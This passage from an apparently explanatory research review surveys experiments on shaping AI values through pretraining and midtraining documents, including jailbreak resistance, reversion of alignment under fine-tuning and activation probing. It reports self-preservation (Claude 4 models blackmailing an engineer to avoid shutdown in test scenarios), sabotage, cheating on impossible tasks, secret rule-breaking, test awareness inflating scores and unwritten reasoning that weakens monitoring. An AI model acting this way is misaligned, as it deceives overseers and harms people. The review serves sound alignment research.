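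The experiment closest to the models' internals removed the refusal direction from their activations. Resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in every model, and the models trained with comments lost the most. The models' choices in the dilemmas also became worse, but those trained with comments from the start still made the best choices. The values they had learned must therefore depend at least partly on something other than the refusal direction, which the experiment does not identify. A more direct test would be to extract the evil direction and the Assistant Axis from models trained with and without comments, and check whether the comments had shifted them. This is feasible because both research groups have published their models.

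### Which wording works

The wording of the comments mattered in the smaller models. Models trained with third-person comments, or with plain summaries in place of value judgements, followed the constitution little better than models given ordinary training. Commenting only on harmful documents or only on harmless ones also worked less well than commenting on both.

Brazilek and Dunn (*Assert, don't describe*, 2026) studied wording more systematically, but in texts about animal welfare rather than AI. They wrote pairs of short passages that differed in one feature. For example, one passage had "sensors have conclusively confirmed" a trapped animal where the other had "preliminary sensor data suggests" one. They fine-tuned base models on 100 passages at a time and measured how strongly the models preferred answers that favoured animal welfare.

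In a model with 1 billion parameters, confident claims and explicit moral words most strengthened the preference for welfare-friendly answers. Hedged language and concrete sensory description weakened it. Most effects had the same direction in a model with 7 billion parameters, but several were much smaller, and the effect of confident claims was no longer distinguishable from chance. Both models already preferred the welfare-friendly answer to 48 of the 50 questions before fine-tuning, so the experiment partly measured how well different wording preserved an existing preference.

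These results only partly explain why fiction did so poorly in *Alignment Pretraining*. Stories tend to describe more than they assert, but Brazilek and Dunn found that narrative structure strengthened the preference. They also found that first-person wording had no effect, which seems to contradict the result for the comments. But in the comments, "I" always followed the marker that later introduced the assistant, so the model could learn that the values were the assistant's. The passages about animals had no such marker.

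## Does what the data instils survive later training?

Post-training can undo what a model learned from its pretraining corpus. Minder and colleagues' comments lost most of their benefit when post-training used ordinary answers. Removing knowledge from the corpus tends to have a more lasting effect, but it is less clear whether a disposition learned from the corpus lasts.

### The pull of pretraining

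A small amount of further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can make a well-behaved assistant unsafe again. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the model is returning to what it learned in pretraining, a tendency the paper calls elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives a passage probability *p*, storing the passage takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so better prediction means better compression. A model with limited capacity that has to compress several datasets together does best by favouring the largest. From this, Ji and colleagues derive what happens to the fit on the older datasets when someone adds a little new data:

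size of dataset × loss of fit to that dataset ≈ the same constant for every dataset

Fine-tuning an aligned model has been compared to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. The alignment data corresponds to the weaker spring because it is much smaller than the pretraining corpus. If the corpus is 10,000 times as large, fine-tuning that worsens the model's fit to the corpus by 0.0001 bits per token would worsen its fit to the alignment data by about 1 bit per token.

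In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama models in three stages and saved the model after each stage. They then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers from later ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which they take as evidence that a model moves towards its pretrained state more easily than away from it. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the two sets of answers may also differ in how easy they are to predict.

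They also trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster and became less safe than the others before the decline levelled off. Safety initially fell faster in larger models and in versions of the small model TinyLlama with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that some fine-tuning examples cause more of this reversion than others, especially those that differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted.

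These results fit the theory but do not prove it. Unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly, so the models may have been learning from them rather than returning to behaviour from pretraining. The derivation also treats the model as if it learned all its data at once, but fine-tuning comes after pretraining. Because of the cost, Ji and colleagues did not test elasticity over a whole training process.

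If the theory is right, it supports changing the pretraining corpus, but not adding a modest set of documents afterwards. With 6 trillion tokens of pretraining and 300 million tokens of added documents, pretraining is 20,000 times larger, and later training should easily displace the documents' effect.

### Teaching Claude its constitution

Anthropic's experience with its own models suggests that added documents can still have a lasting effect. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame a gap in post-training, which was then mostly chat and hardly covered situations where the model acts through software tools. They think the model fell back on its pretraining, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acting as an AI in such a story might. In one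 test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They therefore trained base models on synthetic documents, followed by a small amount of ordinary chat training. The documents were of several kinds:

- stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave
- blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other texts that discuss the constitution
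- stories about an AI that handles difficult conversations calmly and sets healthy boundaries, with narration that explains its decisions.

Fourteen million tokens of the stories significantly reduced misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, although the stories were not written around those tests. A large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The rate was still falling as the researchers increased the text to 350 million tokens.

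Models learned the contents of the constitution less well when the researchers turned the same material into conversations. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models pick up facts mainly from documents, and learn from chat mainly how to use them.

A separate experiment on post-training showed that explanations also mattered. Training on about 10,000 examples of the assistant resisting temptations like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers included reasoning about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked as well on these tests and better on a broader automated audit.

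Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effect of the documents lasts by running reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had received only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three had first trained on documents about the constitution, and then each received either ordinary fine-tuning, examples of harmless behaviour, or answers about Claude's values. The advantage of the documents and the better fine-tuning data persisted throughout reinforcement learning, which they conclude added to it.

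However, this reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. The experiment does not show what would happen if training rewarded something else. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would make a model less likely to learn to cheat when training tasks encourage it.

### Using documents to steer what examples teach

In Model Spec Midtraining (Li, Wichers et al., 2026), developers first train a model on documents about a specification of its intended values, then fine-tune it on examples of good behaviour. If the documents explain the values behind the behaviour, the model may generalise from the examples to those values instead of to something narrower.

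In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues re-tested the models Li's team released. The table shows how often two 32-billion-parameter models misbehaved in scenarios similar to Anthropic's.

| Model | Ordinary instruction training | Fine-tuned on good behaviour | Documents, then the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 67% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 14% | 11% |

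The documents made a very large difference to Qwen2.5 and a small one to Qwen3. But documents can also change behaviour on their own, without affecting what the model learns from the examples. To separate the two effects, Baines and colleagues calculate an interaction:

interaction = score with both − score with fine-tuning only − score with documents only + score with neither

For example, if these scores are 0.70, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.30, the interaction is 0.15. Together, the documents and the fine-tuning raise the score by 0.15 more than the sum of their separate effects.

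They measured this in six models, using a toy problem from the original work. One set of documents linked liking cream cheese to affordability, and another linked it to America. The fine-tuning examples showed only a preference for cream cheese, and the test measured how much the model valued affordability or America in general. Of the 12 interactions across the six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The model with the largest interaction for affordability (0.20) had almost none for America. Documents can therefore steer what a model learns from examples, but whether they do depends on the model and the value.

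### Three versions of one reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much weaker effect. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, taken from the dataset of Tice and colleagues, and another on 230,000 documents about badly behaved AIs. The third was trained on neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training, which used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other questions with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training so it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

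On the multiple-choice questions that inspired the documents, the version trained on documents about good AIs scored best and the version trained on documents about bad AIs scored worst. The gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and even smaller on questions taken from a textbook.

The two versions trained on documents scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. Of the other two tests, the version trained on documents about good AIs did better on one about blackmail, and the version trained on documents about bad AIs did better on one about concern for people's long-term well-being. The three versions did not differ significantly in their average scores on the agent tests, which included coding tasks that were impossible without cheating and situations where a model could secretly break rules.

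Models trained on either set of documents, including the set about bad AIs, had chat scores as good as or better than those of the model trained without the documents. OpenAI suggests that text about either kind of AI may make alignment more prominent in the model, which might help it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. The documents might also help a model recognise that it is being tested, which would raise its scores without making it safer in use.

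This makes Anthropic's result harder to interpret. Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on documents about good AIs with models trained without them, so some of the fall in blackmail might come from training on any text about AI ethics, however the AIs in it behave.

### 164 examples against 190 million tokens

Baines and colleagues designed a task in which documents and later examples could conflict. In an invented world, an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which sets criteria such as skill and how few voyages a crew has had that year. The researchers midtrained models on documents about clerks who follow the charter, documents about clerks who maximise profit, or unrelated text.

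Midtraining used 190 million tokens. After ordinary instruction training, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 8,192 example assignments. In the basic version, the charter and the profit rule gave the same crew in every example. In other versions, the researchers replaced 164 examples (2 per cent) with cases where the two rules gave different crews. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the charter's crew in tests where the rules gave different crews.

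| Midtraining documents | All examples fit both rules | 164 examples favour profit | 164 examples favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the examples fitted both rules, the documents determined which one the model followed. But 164 examples in favour of profit reduced how often the model followed the charter from 90 to 13 per cent.

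With these examples included, choosing the cheapest crew fitted all 8,192 examples, while following the charter fitted only 8,028. The documents could determine which rule the model learned when both fitted equally well, but they could not outweigh a small amount of evidence for one of them. Post-training data for real assistants probably contain similar evidence, for instance when people reward a flattering answer over an honest one.

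More midtraining hardly helped. Models midtrained on 1 billion tokens still followed the charter only 17 per cent of the time after the 164 profit examples. The effect of the profit documents was harder to override. After 164 examples that favoured the charter, the model trained on profit documents followed it 38 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the model trained on unrelated text. Baines and colleagues saw no comparable resistance in their other models.

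Model Spec Midtraining held up somewhat better in a similar test. When 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the specification, misbehaviour in Qwen2.5 rose from 6 to 31 per cent, while the same model without the midtraining documents reached 65 per cent. Qwen2.5 lost its advantage over a model with only ordinary instruction training when 20 per cent of the examples were contradictory, while Qwen3 kept its advantage until the share reached 80 per cent.

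### Rules without examples

Developers cannot demonstrate good behaviour in every situation, so they hope that documents will cover the rest. To test whether documents do this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that all favoured the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew. One of the two missing rules excludes crews that have completed three voyages that week.

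The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents about the charter. For the two rules missing from the demonstrations, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

Some of this benefit came from worked examples in the documents. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two missing rules with general descriptions, the gain shrank in both models. In a smaller Gemma model fine-tuned on ambiguous examples, the usual documents raised charter-following from 22 to 65 per cent, but documents without any worked examples raised it to only 37 per cent. Describing good conduct may therefore be much less effective than showing examples of it, even when both appear in ordinary-looking text.

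A second task used "Python 4", an invented programming language with rules such as writing AND in capitals. After midtraining on documents about the language, and then ordinary instruction training, GLM-4.5-Air followed four rules in 75 per cent of the tests designed for them. Fine-tuning it on about 1,000 examples that never needed these rules lowered the figure to 50 per cent. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figure fell from 48 to 9 per cent. The effect of documents can evidently fade even when later examples do not contradict them.

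Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the charter documents in the crew task. In a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to answer without written reasoning, the documents raised charter-following by about 8 percentage points, much less than with supervised fine-tuning.

These findings come mostly from single training runs on two artificial tasks. Baines and colleagues also expect that AI companies have more effective methods than the public ones used in this work.

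### Why the results differ

Differences in later training explain much of the disagreement. The reinforcement learning in Anthropic's experiment rewarded the same kind of behaviour as the documents, and the benefit lasted. OpenAI's reasoning training did not deal with safety, and most of the effect disappeared. In the crew task, a few examples that contradicted the documents largely overrode them. This pattern also fits work by Cho and colleagues, cited by Baines and colleagues, in which midtraining on a constitution helped in several settings but helped less when models faced pressure or conflict.

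The kind of document may also matter. Anthropic's texts explained the values of one named character, Claude, and later training was for that same character. OpenAI used accounts of many fictional AIs, and the charter documents described clerks in an invented world. A model could learn how such characters behave without treating them as a guide to its own behaviour. This would fit Minder and colleagues' finding that comments worked best when post-training kept the same voice and values. However, charter-following did not change much when Baines and colleagues added to the fine-tuning answers statements that identified the assistant as a dispatch clerk and mentioned the charter.

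All these experiments added documents after pretraining, so they provide little evidence about tendencies that form during it. OpenAI suggests that earlier training might have a more lasting effect. Minder and colleagues' results on moral dilemmas support this, but their models did not go through extensive reinforcement learning, so nobody knows whether the advantage of training earlier would survive it.

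Finally, the tests differ in how closely they resemble the training text. OpenAI's documents had a clear effect on questions about the same situations but no consistent effect on realistic tasks. Resemblance cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's stories also differed greatly from its blackmail tests and still had an effect. Anthropic has since become more cautious. In December, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues reported more encouraging results, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly.

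A direct comparison would require training copies of one model separately on Anthropic's documents, OpenAI's documents and unrelated text, then giving each copy several kinds of later training. It would also need a set of documents about badly behaved AIs, to check whether it matters what the documents say about AIs or only that they are about AIs.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

GLM-4.5-Air could still describe the charter after it had largely stopped following it. Baines and colleagues gave a quiz on the charter to two versions of the model, one that followed it 90 per cent of the time and one that followed it 13 per cent of the time after training on the 164 profit examples. The two scored almost the same. Both could state the rules when asked how they would choose a crew, and their answers to general questions were about equally likely to favour rules over profit. A developer who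 only talked to the two models would have found no important difference between them.

After reinforcement learning, a Gemma model that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word, used it to narrow down the crews, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. In another Gemma model, naming the charter in the prompt made little difference to compliance, but listing all its rules increased it.

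Among Kutasov and colleagues' models, those that recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product, so the model had learned about Claude's character without fully adopting it.

Measuring activations could show where the model's knowledge of the charter stops influencing its choice. The two GLM-4.5-Air versions are well suited to this because they had the same midtraining and differ in only 164 fine-tuning examples. Researchers could train a linear probe to read which crew the charter favours from the model's activations as it works on an assignment. They could then replace the activations carrying this information with those from a similar assignment in which the charter favours a different crew, and see whether the model's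 choice changes accordingly.

| Possible reason for choosing profit | Can a probe read the charter's choice? | Does changing that information change the crew? |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer works out what the charter requires | No better than in a model without charter documents | No |
| It works this out but does not use it | Yes | No |
| It uses it, but price counts for more | Yes | Yes, when the prices are close |

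The comparison with a model without charter documents is necessary because the prompt contains every number the charter needs, so a powerful probe could compute the answer from them even if the model doesn't. After the 164 profit examples, the model still followed the charter more often when the charter's crew cost only slightly more than the cheapest, which hints at the last explanation. But this could also be because small price differences are harder for the model to detect.

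Similar measurements could show whether Anthropic's documents change the character the model plays. Researchers could extract the Assistant Axis, or directions for traits such as evil, before and after reinforcement learning in models trained with and without the documents. The evidence on whether such directions last is mixed, since evil directions from pretraining kept their effect in Olmo 3 but mostly lost it in Apertus.

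Kutasov and colleagues, OpenAI, and Baines and colleagues all judged their models by what the models wrote or did. Written reasoning gave the best clue in the crew task, but it may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that this makes monitoring activations directly more urgent.
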